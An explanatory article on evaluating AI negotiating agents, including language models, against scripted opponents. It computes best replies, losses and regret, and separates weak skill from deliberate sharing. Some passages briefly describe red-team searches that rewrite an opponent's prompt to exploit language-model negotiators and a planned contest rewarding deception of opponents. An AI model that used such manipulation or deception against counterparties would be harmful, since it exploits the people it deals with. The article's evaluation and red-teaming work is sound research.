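# Scripted negotiation opponents as tests of whether an AI agent bargains badly or shares on purpose

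## What is a scripted negotiation opponent, and why test an AI agent against one?

A scripted negotiation opponent is a computer program that bargains by a fixed, known rule. It may demand the same price until time runs out, lower its price on a timetable, or copy the other side's concessions. Researchers in automated negotiation, the branch of computer science that builds programs to bargain for people or firms, have written such programs since the 1990s, either as agents in their own right or as practice opponents for more sophisticated ones.

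Scripted opponents also make an AI agent's performance easier to measure, because anyone who knows the script's rule can work out the best result it allows and compare the agent's actual result with it. The agent is now often a large language model that has been given a role, a valuation and the power to make and accept offers. An agent that gets less than it could have may have bargained badly, or it may have been willing to leave something to the other side. The shortfall is the same either way, and the main difficulty is telling the two cases apart.

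### The bargaining problem

Suppose a buyer and a seller haggle over a good that the buyer values at 100 and that costs the seller 40 to supply. At a price p, the buyer gains 100 − p and the seller gains p − 40, so their gains always add up to 60. The price determines only how they divide this surplus. At a price of 70, each gains 30.

A party's reservation value is the worst deal it would still accept. Here that is a price of 100 for the buyer and 40 for the seller, because their outside options, meaning what they get if there is no deal, are worth zero. If another shop sold the same good for 80, the buyer's outside option would be worth 20. The buyer would then refuse any price above 80, and the surplus over both outside options would fall from 60 to 40. *What to Bid and When to Stop* (Baarslag, 2014), a doctoral thesis that sets out much of the field's vocabulary, equates the reservation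 value with the worth of the best alternative and adds that no rational agent should offer or accept less.

The prices from 40 to 100 form the zone of agreement, the set of deals that leave both parties at least as well off as no deal. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, in *Automated Negotiation*, describe bargaining as a search through possible deals in which each party has a region it would accept. If the regions do not overlap, no deal is possible. If the other shop charged 35, the zone would be empty, and a buyer that left without an agreement would have done nothing wrong.

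The usual procedure is the alternating-offers protocol, which *Unanimously Acceptable Agreements for Negotiation Teams in Unpredictable Domains* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydogan and colleagues, 2016) credits to the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 work. One party makes an offer, the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer, and they take turns until one accepts or the deadline passes. The example has ten rounds. In each, the seller names a price, the buyer accepts it or makes a counter-offer, and the seller accepts the counter-offer or lets the round end. Unless stated otherwise, the script plays the seller and the AI agent plays the buyer. If the tenth round ends without a deal, both get zero.

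Payoffs also shrink by 10% each round, so a deal in round t pays each side its gain times 0.9 to the power t − 1. The two parties have 60 to divide in the first round, 39.4 in the fifth and 23.2 in the tenth. Baarslag argues that without deadlines and discounting, neither side has any incentive to accept, and an agent could keep making proposals indefinitely just to learn what the other side likes. His own experiments limit each session by time, typically to three minutes, so nobody knows in advance how many offers there will be. A limit on rounds removes that uncertainty, so an analyst can reason backwards from the last round to the first.

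Much of the research concerns contracts with several issues, such as price, delivery date and warranty. An agent scores each possible contract with a utility, a number usually between 0 and 1, which in the simplest case is a weighted sum of its scores on the separate issues. In a negotiation over price alone, the seller receives whatever the buyer gives up, apart from what delay destroys. With several issues, an agent can also sign a contract when another would have been better for both sides. Economists call a deal Pareto optimal when no such improvement is left. An agent that signs a deal that isn't Pareto optimal has wasted value, which is hard to explain as generosity because a generous agent would also have preferred the better contract.

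### What a script consists of

A script needs a rule for what to offer and a rule for when to accept. Baarslag's thesis divides every negotiating agent into these two parts and an optional third, a model of what the opponent wants. He and his colleagues separated more than twenty published agents into these parts without changing how the agents behaved. Most scripts in this subject have no opponent model.

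The offer rule turns the state of the negotiation into a target utility, and the program then looks for an offer close to that target. A *hardliner* always targets the best outcome for itself. In *Boulware* and *Conceder* scripts, the target depends only on time, falling late for Boulware and early for Conceder. In a *tit-for-tat* script, it depends on the other side's recent concessions. The target determines the offer when price is the only issue, but when there are several issues, many contracts may be equally close to the target. The time-dependent scripts that Baarslag describes then pick one of these at random, which adds chance to an otherwise fixed rule.

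In *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013) surveyed the acceptance rules used by agents in the first big competition and by well-known agents from the literature. The most common rule was to accept an offer that is at least as good for the agent as the one it is about to make. Some agents compare the incoming offer with their own previous offer instead. Others accept anything above a constant threshold, or anything at all after a certain time, and several combine these conditions. For example, IAMhaggler accepts any offer that is worth at least 0.88 to it or comes within about two per cent of its own last or next demand.

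A simple script for the seller in the example shows what difference the acceptance rule makes. The seller opens at 100, cuts its price by 10 each round until it reaches 50, and stays there. It uses the common acceptance rule, except that in round ten it has no next offer, so it compares the counter-offer with the price it has just asked. The table gives the lowest counter-offer the seller would accept in each round and the resulting discounted gains.

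| Round | Seller asks | Lowest counter-offer accepted | Buyer gains | Seller gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 80 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| 4 | 70 | 60 | 29.2 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | 32.8 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 50 | 50 | 29.5 | 5.9 |

From round six on, waiting only shrinks the buyer's gain. The best reply, the behaviour that earns the buyer the most against this script, is therefore to hold out until round five and then offer 50, for a gain of 32.8. A buyer that never made counter-offers and only chose when to accept could gain at most 29.5, by taking 50 in round six. The difference comes entirely from the acceptance rule, which lets a buyer that knows the rule get each price one round early. If the script compared counter-offers with its previous price instead, that advantage would disappear. Two tests with the same concession schedule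 can therefore have different best replies if their acceptance rules differ, so a report should state both the schedule and the rule.

### Where the scripts come from

Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings gave these scripts their standard form in a 1998 paper on negotiation decision functions, which are formulas that turn the time elapsed, the resources left or the other side's recent moves into the next offer. Game theorists had already solved some bargaining problems exactly, but they assumed players who could consider every possible strategy. Jennings and colleagues point out that the number of strategies and interactions to search grows exponentially, so the optimal strategy generally can't be computed. The decision functions were a practical substitute, meant to produce agents that would do reasonably well. Other people could later compute exact best replies to them, but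 this was something of a by-product.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) gave researchers a shared way to test negotiating agents when it began in 2010. In this yearly tournament, research groups enter programs that bargain against each other. It ran on Genius, a simulation environment from Delft and its partners that stores agents and negotiation scenarios and lets researchers run any agent against any other. According to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, seven participants entered the first edition, and the total has since passed 850. The competition publishes its agents' code, so anyone can read the rules that a large number of opponents follow.

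The recent editions involve more than a buyer and a seller haggling over one price. In 2025, 142 researchers in 42 teams took part, and both leagues ran on a newer platform, NegMAS. In the Automated Negotiation League, one agent bargained with several others in sequence, and its reward depended on the combination of deals it had made, much as a job hunter collects several offers and keeps only the best. In the Supply Chain Management League, agents ran factories and negotiated with many suppliers and customers at once. The organisers also held a pilot in which conference participants bargained against programs in a total of 1,456 negotiations. For 2026 they planned a league with human negotiators, probably adding language models, and a two-party contest that rewards an agent both for its deal and for how well it deceives its opponent. The deception contest is nearly the opposite of a scripted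 test, which depends on the evaluator knowing what the opponent will do.

The old scripts are still in use, though. SAC Agent, one of the two joint winners of the 2025 Automated Negotiation League, concedes as a function of time, at a speed set by a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). For the second year running, the winners of both tracks in the supply-chain league relied more on rules of thumb about their market than on elaborate models of their opponents.

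### Fixed opponents as measuring devices

ANAC rankings show who won but little about how, and an agent's score depends on who else entered. According to Baarslag's analysis of the 2011 tournament, the winner, HardHeaded, was a fairly simple and inflexible program with many hard-coded parameters. Baarslag's explanation for its win is that an inflexible agent does well when enough of its rivals adapt to its demands. Against equally inflexible agents, the same program might have failed.

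To isolate an agent's own behaviour, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, replaced the field of opponents with two fixed ones. The competitive one, Hardliner, demands its best outcome and never moves. The cooperative one, Conceder Linear, lowers its demand in a straight line over time, from its best outcome to its worst. They wanted opponents that were simple, so that the results would reflect the tested agent, that would not end the negotiation too soon, and that behaved the same way every time. A program that makes random offers failed the last two requirements, and one that accepts at once would have given the tested agent no time to show its behaviour.

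The paper measures how much an agent concedes by its concession rate. This takes the offer least favourable to the agent and divides its distance from the agent's best outcome by the distance between that best outcome and the opponent's favourite. Zero means the agent never moved from its best outcome, and one means it offered the opponent's favourite. In the running example, a buyer that starts at 40 and goes no higher than 70 has a concession rate of 0.5. The paper uses this rate rather than the final payoff because a negotiation that breaks down gives both sides a payoff of zero, however much they had been prepared to concede.

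They ran the seven entrants of ANAC 2010 and several standard scripts through two scenarios, with each agent playing both roles. In one, a maker of bicycle parts and a bicycle builder had sharply opposed interests over 180 possible contracts. In the other, England and Zimbabwe negotiated over tobacco control, with 576 possible agreements and some common ground. Baarslag's thesis later sorted the agents into four types. Competitors concede little to either opponent, while conceders (the type, not the script of that name) concede to both. Matchers concede only to the cooperative opponent, and inverters concede to the tough opponent but exploit the cooperative one.

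| Agent | Rate against Conceder Linear | Rate against Hardliner | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | 0.00 | 0.00 | Competitor |
| IAMhaggler | 0.02 | 0.27 | Competitor |
| Agent K (winner, 2010) | 0.12 | 0.18 | Competitor |
| Yushu | 0.11 | 0.95 | Inverter |
| Boulware | 0.14 | 1.00 | Inverter |
| Agent Smith | 0.46 | 1.00 | Conceder |
| Conceder | 0.63 | 1.00 | Conceder |
| Simple Nice Tit for Tat | 0.42 | 0.01 | Matcher |

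Baarslag acknowledges that the borders between the types are arbitrary. The labels also imply more than the measurements support. Boulware is classed as an inverter, which suggests that it reads its opponent and does the opposite, but it ignores its opponent's offers when making its own. It is classed this way because it always concedes late. A soft opponent agrees to a deal before those concessions begin, while a hardliner keeps the negotiation open until Boulware has made them all. The concession rate also covers only the offers an agent makes, not the ones it accepts. A buyer that bids 40 throughout and then accepts a price of 100 in the last round has a concession rate of zero, even though it gains nothing from the deal.

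How well the rate predicts payoffs depends on the opponent. Among the agents of ANAC 2011 and the standard scripts, it accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in payoff against Conceder Linear, where conceding less meant earning more, but only 20 per cent against Hardliner. Later researchers used the four types to choose opponents. For example, Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders*, used three of them to test how groups of agents should bargain as a team.

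### Weak skill or a willingness to share

Agent Smith, a 2010 tournament entry near the bottom of the table, conceded almost half the distance to a soft opponent and the whole distance to a hard one. It finished last in the tournament, and Baarslag and colleagues, in their study of acceptance rules, attributed the low ranking to a mistake in the code that decided when to accept. Someone who saw only the concession figures might think it was the most generous entrant that year. AlmostEqualAgent, one of the three joint winners of the simpler track in the 2025 supply-chain league, is an opposite case. It aims to share the surplus in proportion and so reach agreements quickly. The league ranks agents by profit alone, so the agent's even-handed offers were a way of making money.

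So neither a generous-looking offer nor a poor result reveals the agent's motive. The agent may have wanted the highest payoff for itself but lacked the skill to get it. For example, it may have misjudged how far the seller would drop the price, lost track of the rounds, or panicked about the deadline. Or the agent may have a sharing preference, a stable willingness to give up some of its own payoff so that the other side gains or the split becomes more equal. According to Baarslag's thesis, an earlier scheme for classifying agents allowed for self-interest, altruism and anything in between, but neither defined these attitudes nor gave a way to quantify them. Economists have had simple formulas that do both since the 1990s.

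The simplest is altruism. The agent values an outcome at its own payoff plus a weight w times the other side's payoff:

V = own + w × other

With w = 0 the agent is purely self-interested, and with w = 1 it cares about the other side as much as about itself. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different formula in 1999, for people who dislike unequal splits:

V = own − a × (amount by which the other side is ahead) − b × (amount by which the agent itself is ahead)

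Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind bothers people at least as much as being ahead, so b is no larger than a, and that b lies between 0 and 1. The two models can predict opposite behavior when the seller is already richer than the buyer, because an altruistic buyer gives to the seller while an inequity-averse buyer wants to take something back.

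Suppose a buyer facing the price-cutting script offers 70 in round three. Both sides gain 24.3, and the buyer's loss, meaning its shortfall from its best possible result, is 8.5. A self-interested buyer might make this offer because it failed to foresee that the price would fall to 50. But the same offer is the right choice for an altruist with a weight between 0.50 and about 0.54, and for an inequity-averse buyer whose b is above one third, so we can't tell from one deal which explanation is correct.

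Because the seller's rule is known, however, we can use some deals to rule out accounts of the buyer's behavior. For example, a buyer that accepts the seller's price of 80 in round three gains 16.2, while the seller gains 32.4. No value of w makes this the best choice. A buyer that puts less weight on the seller's gain than on its own would do better by offering 70 in the same round, and a buyer that puts at least equal weight on the seller's gain should have accepted 100 at the start, before delay reduced the gains. Inequity aversion doesn't explain the deal either, because an even split was available in round three and would have given the buyer more. If the buyer knew the seller's rule, accepting 80 was a mistake under all three accounts.

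This kind of reasoning doesn't work when the opponent is a second language model instead of a script. If the two models settle on 70 in round three, an evaluator can't tell from the transcript whether the seller was about to come down to 50, in which case the buyer gave up a good deal of money, or would have stayed at 70 for the rest of the game, in which case the buyer lost nothing by agreeing. The evaluator can estimate what the seller would have done by rerunning the conversation from that point many times, but the estimate holds only for that model, prompt and message history, and even a differently worded counter-offer changes the history. The seller's motives are also as unclear as the buyer's. A price of 70 could come from two equally strong hard bargainers, two models that both favor even splits, or a generous buyer and a timid seller. Game theory can supply a rule for the seller's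 behavior only by assumption. Baarslag notes that its equilibrium strategies assume both sides are fully rational, but the test was supposed to find out whether a language model bargains rationally.

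## How is a loss to a fixed opponent measured?

An agent's loss is the payoff the best reply would have earned minus the payoff the agent got. The negotiation transcript shows the agent's payoff, but someone has to compute the best reply's payoff.

The best move in a negotiation normally depends on what the other side will do, which depends in turn on what the other side expects. A script has no expectations and follows a fixed rule, so it is part of the environment, and only the agent still has decisions to make. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that, in games generally, fixing one player's policy leaves a single-agent problem, and the best reply is the optimal solution to that problem.

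### Working backwards from the deadline

The price-cutting seller from the running example lowers its price by 10 a round until it reaches 50. In round ten it accepts 50, which is worth 19.4 to the buyer after discounting. In round nine it also accepts 50, which is then worth 21.5, so a buyer that reaches round nine should close there. The same comparison favours closing in every round back to the fifth, where closing yields the 32.8 found earlier. Before the fifth round, the seller's price is still at least 60, and the buyer does better to wait.

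The calculation gives the right move for every round, including rounds that a good buyer never reaches, so an evaluator can see where an agent went wrong as well as how much it lost. A buyer that closes at 50 in round seven, for example, gains 26.6, and its mistake was not closing in round five or six.

The method also works for scripts that involve chance, with expected payoffs in place of certain ones. Baarslag solved the case of an opponent that makes random offers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the agent, and that accepts nothing. Suppose there is no discounting. With one offer still to come, the agent can expect 0.5 from waiting, so it should accept anything better than that now. With two offers to come, waiting is worth 0.625: half the time the next offer beats 0.5 and is worth 0.75 on average, and otherwise the agent turns it down and expects 0.5 from the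 last one. In general, if v(j) is the value of waiting with j offers to come,

v(j) = ½ + ½ × v(j − 1)², starting from v(0) = 0

With ten offers to come, the value is 0.861. Over 5,000 simulated ten-round negotiations, an agent using these thresholds averaged 86 per cent of the pie, as the formula predicts, and beat every entrant from the 2010 and 2011 competitions. Many of those entrants accept any offer above a constant threshold. With two offers to come, the best constant threshold is one third, which earns 0.593 instead of 0.625.

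Because the offers vary by chance, a single bad result also proves little. An agent that turns down 0.6 with two offers left, and then receives 0.2 and 0.3, has played correctly but been unlucky. Against such a script, the loss is a difference between averages, so the evaluator needs many runs to estimate it.

Baarslag's formula covers only the decision to accept. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds the best sequence of offers for an agent with a given reservation value, provided the opponent's chance of accepting each offer stays the same over time. If the script reacts to the agent's earlier moves, as tit-for-tat does, the evaluator must compute a value for every history that the script's rule treats differently. This is easy for one price and ten rounds, but it soon becomes impractical for contracts with many issues.

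### What the agent could have known

The best reply to the price-cutting seller is to wait for round five, but only a buyer that knows the script can be sure of that. Suppose the buyer may face either of two sellers. Both ask 90 in round one and accept nothing below their current asking price, but one is a hardliner who stays at 90, while the other drops to 55 in round two. A buyer that knows which seller it faces accepts the hardliner's price at once and gains 10, or waits for the other seller's price to drop and gains 40.5.

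A buyer without this information must act the same way in round one whichever seller it faces. If it waits and the seller turns out to be the hardliner, it can still accept 90 in round two and gain 9. Waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of meeting the softer seller is above about 3 per cent, but against the hardliner it leaves the buyer 1 short of the informed best reply. An evaluator who used the informed standard would therefore record a loss of 1 for a buyer that made no mistake.

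The fair standard for an agent told nothing about its opponent is the best result anyone could achieve with the same information. To calculate it, the evaluator must specify how likely each script is. If the two sellers are equally likely, the best uninformed buyer averages 24.75 and the informed one 25.25. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a suite of negotiation tests for language models, computes a reference policy of this uninformed kind.

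Baarslag's experiments with hardliner, Boulware and Conceder scripts showed the gap between the two standards. An agent given perfect information about every future offer outperformed all the others, and Baarslag treats its score as a theoretical upper bound. The best agent without that information predicted the coming offers by fitting a statistical curve to the earlier ones. Part of its shortfall from the upper bound came from not knowing the script, and greater bargaining skill could not have removed that part.

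### Loss, share of surplus and regret

Many studies report an agent's share of the surplus, its own gain divided by the total gain available. This share is a poor measure of how well the agent played, because the most an agent can gain depends on its opponent. A buyer that pays a hardliner 90 in round one gets 10 of the 60 available, a share of 17 per cent, and its loss is zero. A buyer that pays the price-cutting seller 90 in round one has the same share but a loss of 22.8.

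Regret, a related term, has more than one meaning. In game theory it is what a player could gain by changing its own strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. Against a single script, this equals the loss. When the opponents are other language models, the evaluator has to choose what to hold constant. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues) measures regret at an equilibrium among the models.

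In machine learning, regret usually compares an agent's total over a series of games with the total that the best single rule would have earned. Suppose a buyer meets the hardliner at 90 and the price-cutting seller, and closes at 90 in round one with both, for a total of 20. The best reply to each seller would have earned 42.8 in total, so the loss is 22.8. The best single closing round for both sellers is round five, which would have earned 39.4, so the regret is 19.4. Regret sets a lower standard than the loss because it compares the buyer with one rule used on both sellers, rather than with the best reply to each.

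### Exploitability when both sides can gain

An agent's loss to one script doesn't show how it would do against a more dangerous one. The usual measure of that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, is exploitability. Timbers and colleagues calculate a player's shortfall by taking the value of the game, which is what the player gets if both sides play optimally, and subtracting what its actual policy gets against the opponent that does best against it. They then average the shortfalls over the players. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses rock loses every game to paper. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, its shortfall is 1, while a player that chooses at random has a shortfall of zero.

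This definition fails in bargaining. In a zero-sum game, the opponent that does best for itself is also the one that hurts the player most. In bargaining, the seller that hurts a buyer most is usually one that refuses every deal, and it gains nothing by doing so. Every buyer gets zero against such a seller, so the measure can't distinguish a good buyer from a bad one. *ApproxED* (2023) measures how much players can benefit from changing their own strategy alone, which is easier to apply to bargaining. In a negotiation, this gives two separate quantities, how much more the agent could have earned against the script and how much the opponent would gain by switching to a more extreme script.

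Suppose a seller asks 70 in round one but would accept any counter-offer of 55 or more. A buyer that pays 70 but would refuse anything higher has a loss of 15, though a tougher seller would get nothing more from it. Another buyer bargains the seller down to 55 and so has no loss. If that buyer would also pay 90 to a seller that refused to move, the seller could gain 35 by refusing to move. The 35 measures how much the buyer rewards toughness. It doesn't measure error, because paying 90 at once is the best reply to a seller that won't move.

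Evaluators can only try some of the possible opponents, so the largest loss they find is a lower bound on the worst case. An agent that loses at most 15 to each of five scripts might lose 40 to a sixth. Even a program built to find weaknesses can miss them. Timbers and colleagues tested two such programs, their own learned opponent and an older method based on a poker rule of thumb, against deliberately bad strategies in a simplified form of two-player poker. Against a player that acts at random, the learned opponent found 99 per cent of the possible winnings and the older method found 65 per cent. Against a player that always calls, the learned opponent found 69 per cent and the older method found 99 per cent.

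For language models, the bound can be far from the true worst case. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had six models divide 100 with an opponent. Each side had costs of 30, so an agreement left 40 to share. The opponent initially took between 20 and 22 on average, which looks like a fair split. Then an automated search repeatedly rewrote the opponent's instructions and kept the versions that earned the most. The improved opponents took between 39 and 65. Anything above 40 means the model accepted a deal worse for it than no deal. The search was limited, so the true worst case may be worse still.

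The measure stops being useful if it covers every conceivable opponent. For any fixed negotiating policy, a proof in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) constructs an opponent that accepts only if the agent opens with the message it is least likely to send. In the running example, this could be a seller that sells the good at cost to buyers who open with one odd sentence and refuses everyone else. The best reply to this seller earns 60, but practically every real buyer earns nothing. Timbers and colleagues mention a similar problem in chess, where a strong program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. A worst-case figure is informative only if the scripts resemble opponents the agent could plausibly meet.

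### Value passed on and value destroyed

When a buyer falls short of the best reply, the missing money may have gone to the seller, or it may have gone to nobody because the deal came late or not at all. With a scripted seller we can compute both sides' payoffs under the best reply and see which it was:

buyer's loss = rise in the seller's gain + fall in the total gain

The table applies this to the main cases. In the first three, the best reply closes in round one.

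| What the buyer does | Buyer's loss | Change in seller's gain | Fall in total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 70 at once to a seller that would have taken 55 | 15 | +15 | 0 |
| Accepts a fixed price of 90 in round four instead of round one | 2.71 | −13.55 | 16.26 |
| Walks away from a fixed price of 90 | 10 | −50 | 60 |
| Offers 70 in round three to the price-cutting seller | 8.5 | +17.7 | −9.2 |

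The buyer that pays 70 loses only what the seller gains. The buyer that accepts 90 three rounds late reduces its gain from 10 to 7.29 and the seller's from 50 to 36.45, so the delay destroys value and none of the buyer's loss goes to the seller. The buyer that walks away eliminates both its gain of 10 and the seller's gain of 50.

The last row is different because the buyer's best reply to the price-cutting seller wastes part of the total. The buyer earns the most by waiting until round five, when the total has shrunk to 39.4. A buyer that settles in round three earns 8.5 less, but the seller earns 17.7 more. Studies that report only the buyer's loss would count settling early as a pure failure, even though it raised the total.

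Some recent work on language models partly separates surplus that is lost from surplus that goes to the opponent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, reports the share of the possible surplus that agents realise before and after discounting. The difference is the surplus lost to delay, and any shortfall before discounting comes from failed or inefficient deals. Both figures measure total surplus, so they don't show who received it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) distinguishes winning too little surplus, accepting deals at a negative payoff, and failing to close deals that would have benefited both sides. Only the last necessarily destroys value, since an agent that overpays without delay transfers money to its opponent.

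### What the split says about motive

An altruistic agent should give value to the seller and destroy little through delay, because it cares about the seller's losses as well as its own. The formula from the previous section, V = own + w × other, predicts giving in fewer cases. If w is below 1, the agent values a unit of its own money more than a unit of the seller's, so it won't pay 70 when 55 would be enough. It gives only when the seller receives more than the gift costs, as with the offer of 70 in round three. Inequity aversion can explain paying 70 at once. A buyer who pays 55 ends up 30 ahead of the seller, and it prefers the equal split at 70 if b, its dislike of being ahead, is above one half.

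Inequity aversion can also prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. At a price of 90 the buyer gains 10 and the seller 50, so the buyer is 40 behind. If its dislike of being behind, a, is above one quarter, it would rather have no deal. People often reject low offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies have found that language models also reject low offers unless instructed to act purely as maximisers. A model that rejects a price of 90 may therefore be acting on a preference about fairness, and a test that counts every breakdown as incompetence would then misclassify it.

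Accepting the same 90 in round four is harder to excuse. Waiting reduces both sides' gains by the same proportion, so a buyer willing to pay 90 should pay it in round one, and a buyer that finds the price too unequal should never pay it. This holds whether the buyer is motivated by self-interest, altruism or inequity aversion, but it assumes that the buyer knew the price was fixed. If it didn't, three rounds of waiting may have been a reasonable way to test whether the seller would lower the price. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents, and found that the statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals that the other players frequently rejected. Some failed offers are part of good bargaining, which is another reason to judge an agent that didn't know the price was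 fixed by the standard for uninformed agents.

Lack of skill can produce every row of the table, and knowing what the other side wants may not prevent this. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told language models what their negotiating partners wanted. The models used this information correctly in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. They often made concessions on points that mattered to the partner without securing anything on the points that mattered most to themselves. This would look like generosity if only the payoffs were considered. So when value passes to the opponent, altruism, inequity aversion and weak skill are all possible explanations. A late deal on unchanged terms destroys value, which points to weak skill if the agent knew the script.

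*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a study from a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reports losses of both kinds. It tests language models in auctions, markets and public goods games simple enough for the researchers to compute the Nash equilibria, meaning sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The models conceded too much, gave way to anchoring and strategic pressure, and frequently reached inefficient outcomes. This combination fits weak skill better than altruism alone, since an altruist has no reason to waste value. However, only the abstract appears to be public, and it omits the models' names, the size of the losses, and whether the same models both conceded too much and reached inefficient outcomes.

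The distance from an equilibrium also differs from the loss to a script. In the running example, the buyer has the last word in every round, so if both sides were fully rational and each knew the other was, the buyer would offer a price at or just above 40 in round one and the seller would accept. A buyer that stuck to this equilibrium strategy against the price-cutting script would lose the whole 32.8, because the script accepts nothing below 50 and they would never reach a deal.

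## What does giving in to a hardliner show?

A hardliner makes one demand and repeats it until the other side accepts or the negotiation ends. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists it among the field's baseline strategies and compares it to a "take-it-or-leave-it" attitude. The other side can make counter-offers, but they don't change the demand, so even in ten rounds of bargaining its only real decision is whether to accept. The hardliner is the easiest script to score, but the results are easy to misread because giving in is often the right choice.

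### The demand and the best reply

Chang's hardliner demands its own best outcome, which in the running example is a price of 100 and leaves the buyer with no gain. A buyer with no outside option then gains nothing whether it accepts or refuses, so we can't judge its skill from its choice. The test works better if the seller demands slightly less, for example by asking 95 in every round and accepting nothing lower.

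The buyer's best reply is to accept the demand at once if that earns it more than its outside option, and otherwise to leave. With an outside option of zero, accepting a price of 95 in round one earns the buyer 5, which is a poor deal but the best one available. Accepting the same price in round ten earns it only 1.9.

Now suppose another shop sells the good for 80, so the buyer's outside option is worth 20. The seller would profit from any price above 40, so any price between 40 and 80 would suit both sides, but the script refuses them all. The buyer should go to the other shop, because accepting 95 would cost it 15 more.

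In the 2011 experiments by Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, Boulware, Conceder and Agent Smith all conceded all the way to Hardliner's demand, which may have been the best they could do against its script. Both sides scored zero if talks broke down, and talks broke down unless the agent accepted Hardliner's demand or offered to meet it. Offers that stopped short of the demand had no effect on the outcome, which helps explain why the concession rate predicted scores so badly against this opponent.

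If a buyer doesn't know the price is fixed, whether it should wait depends on its outside option. If it thinks the seller might drop to 70 in round two and it has no outside option, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of a drop is above about 2 per cent. With an outside option of 20 that also shrinks by 10 per cent a round, the chance must be above about 22 per cent. A buyer with a better alternative should therefore stop waiting sooner. An evaluator needs to know an agent's outside option to interpret its decision to walk out after one offer.

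### Which responses fit which explanation

Accepting 95 at once fits almost every account of the buyer when its outside option is zero. A self-interested buyer accepts because 5 is more than nothing. An altruist accepts for the same reason and also values the seller's gain of 55. A buyer that dislikes unequal splits accepts if its dislike is mild. The deal leaves this buyer 50 behind the seller, so under Fehr and Schmidt's formula it is worth 5 − 50a to the buyer, where a is the weight it puts on being behind. Walking away is worth zero, so the buyer refuses only if a is above 0.1.

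That threshold is low, but it rises quickly as the price falls. It is 0.25 at a fixed price of 90 and 1 at a fixed price of 80. If inequity aversion is why a buyer refuses 95 but accepts 90, its penalty weight is between 0.1 and 0.25.

A buyer might also refuse because it wrongly expects the price to fall, or because it wants to hurt the seller, which amounts to a negative weight on the seller's gain. Refusal can also come from a bargaining habit that works against other opponents. Chang trained neural networks to bargain by trial and error against several kinds of opponent. Against some that respond to the other side's behaviour, the networks learned to get fairer deals by using non-credible threats, meaning threats that a bargainer would do better to drop than to carry out. A hardliner doesn't react to such threats, so a buyer that makes one loses its 5.

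With an outside option of 20, accepting a price of 95 is much more informative. A self-interested buyer that understands the offer would never accept it. Neither would an inequity-averse buyer, since the deal leaves it with less than it would get at the other shop and far behind the seller. An altruistic buyer might, because it compares 5 + 55w with 20, where w is its weight on the seller's gain, and accepts if w is above about 0.27.

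The split between value passed on and value destroyed can't show whether the buyer is an altruist or has made a mistake. The buyer gives up 15 and the seller gains 55, so the total rises by 40, as an altruist would want, but a buyer that had misread the price would produce the same figures. The size of the outside option is slightly more informative. At an outside option of 30, an altruist must put a weight above 0.45 on the seller's gain to accept, and at 60 the weight must be above 1. Beyond 60 the deal destroys value, and only a buyer that cared more about the seller than about itself would want it. A buyer with a fixed weight that accepts a price of 95 when its outside option is worth 30 should also accept that price when the option is worth 20.

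The table gathers these cases for a buyer that knows the seller will never move.

| Outside option | What the buyer does | Buyer's loss | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accepts 95 at once | 0 | Self-interest, altruism, or inequity aversion with a below 0.1 |
| 0 | Accepts 95 in round four | 1.4 | A mistake |
| 0 | Refuses throughout | 5 | Inequity aversion with a above 0.1, spite, or a mistake |
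| 20 | Leaves at once | 0 | Self-interest, inequity aversion, or altruism with w below 0.27 |
| 20 | Accepts 95 at once | 15 | Altruism with w above 0.27, or a mistake |

So to learn something from an agent giving in, an evaluator should look at cases where the agent had a better alternative. The largest published set of such cases for language models comes from an experiment with a script called "tough".

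### The "tough" experiment

Smithline and colleagues presented their study at a 2025 workshop of ICML, another large machine-learning conference. In their game, two agents divide a set of items that each values in its own way. Delay shrinks the payoffs, and each agent has an outside option. The researchers wrote prompts with seven increasing levels of strategic guidance and tested nine language-model agents, including versions of GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini and Claude. They also included baselines, some of them simple rules of thumb and others policies trained on the game with reinforcement learning.

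One of the rules of thumb, "tough", offers the other side a single item, keeps everything else and never changes its offer. Accepting is correct when that item is worth more to the agent than its outside option. The most relevant figures exclude those cases by counting only acceptances worth less than the outside option.

Two agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended roughly half of their turns against "tough" in this way. The variant of the same model that reasons at length before answering did so in about a quarter of its turns. An agent can accept only once in a negotiation but may take several turns, so the share of negotiations that ended badly was at least as high as these figures. According to the study's abstract, "tough" also exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini models.

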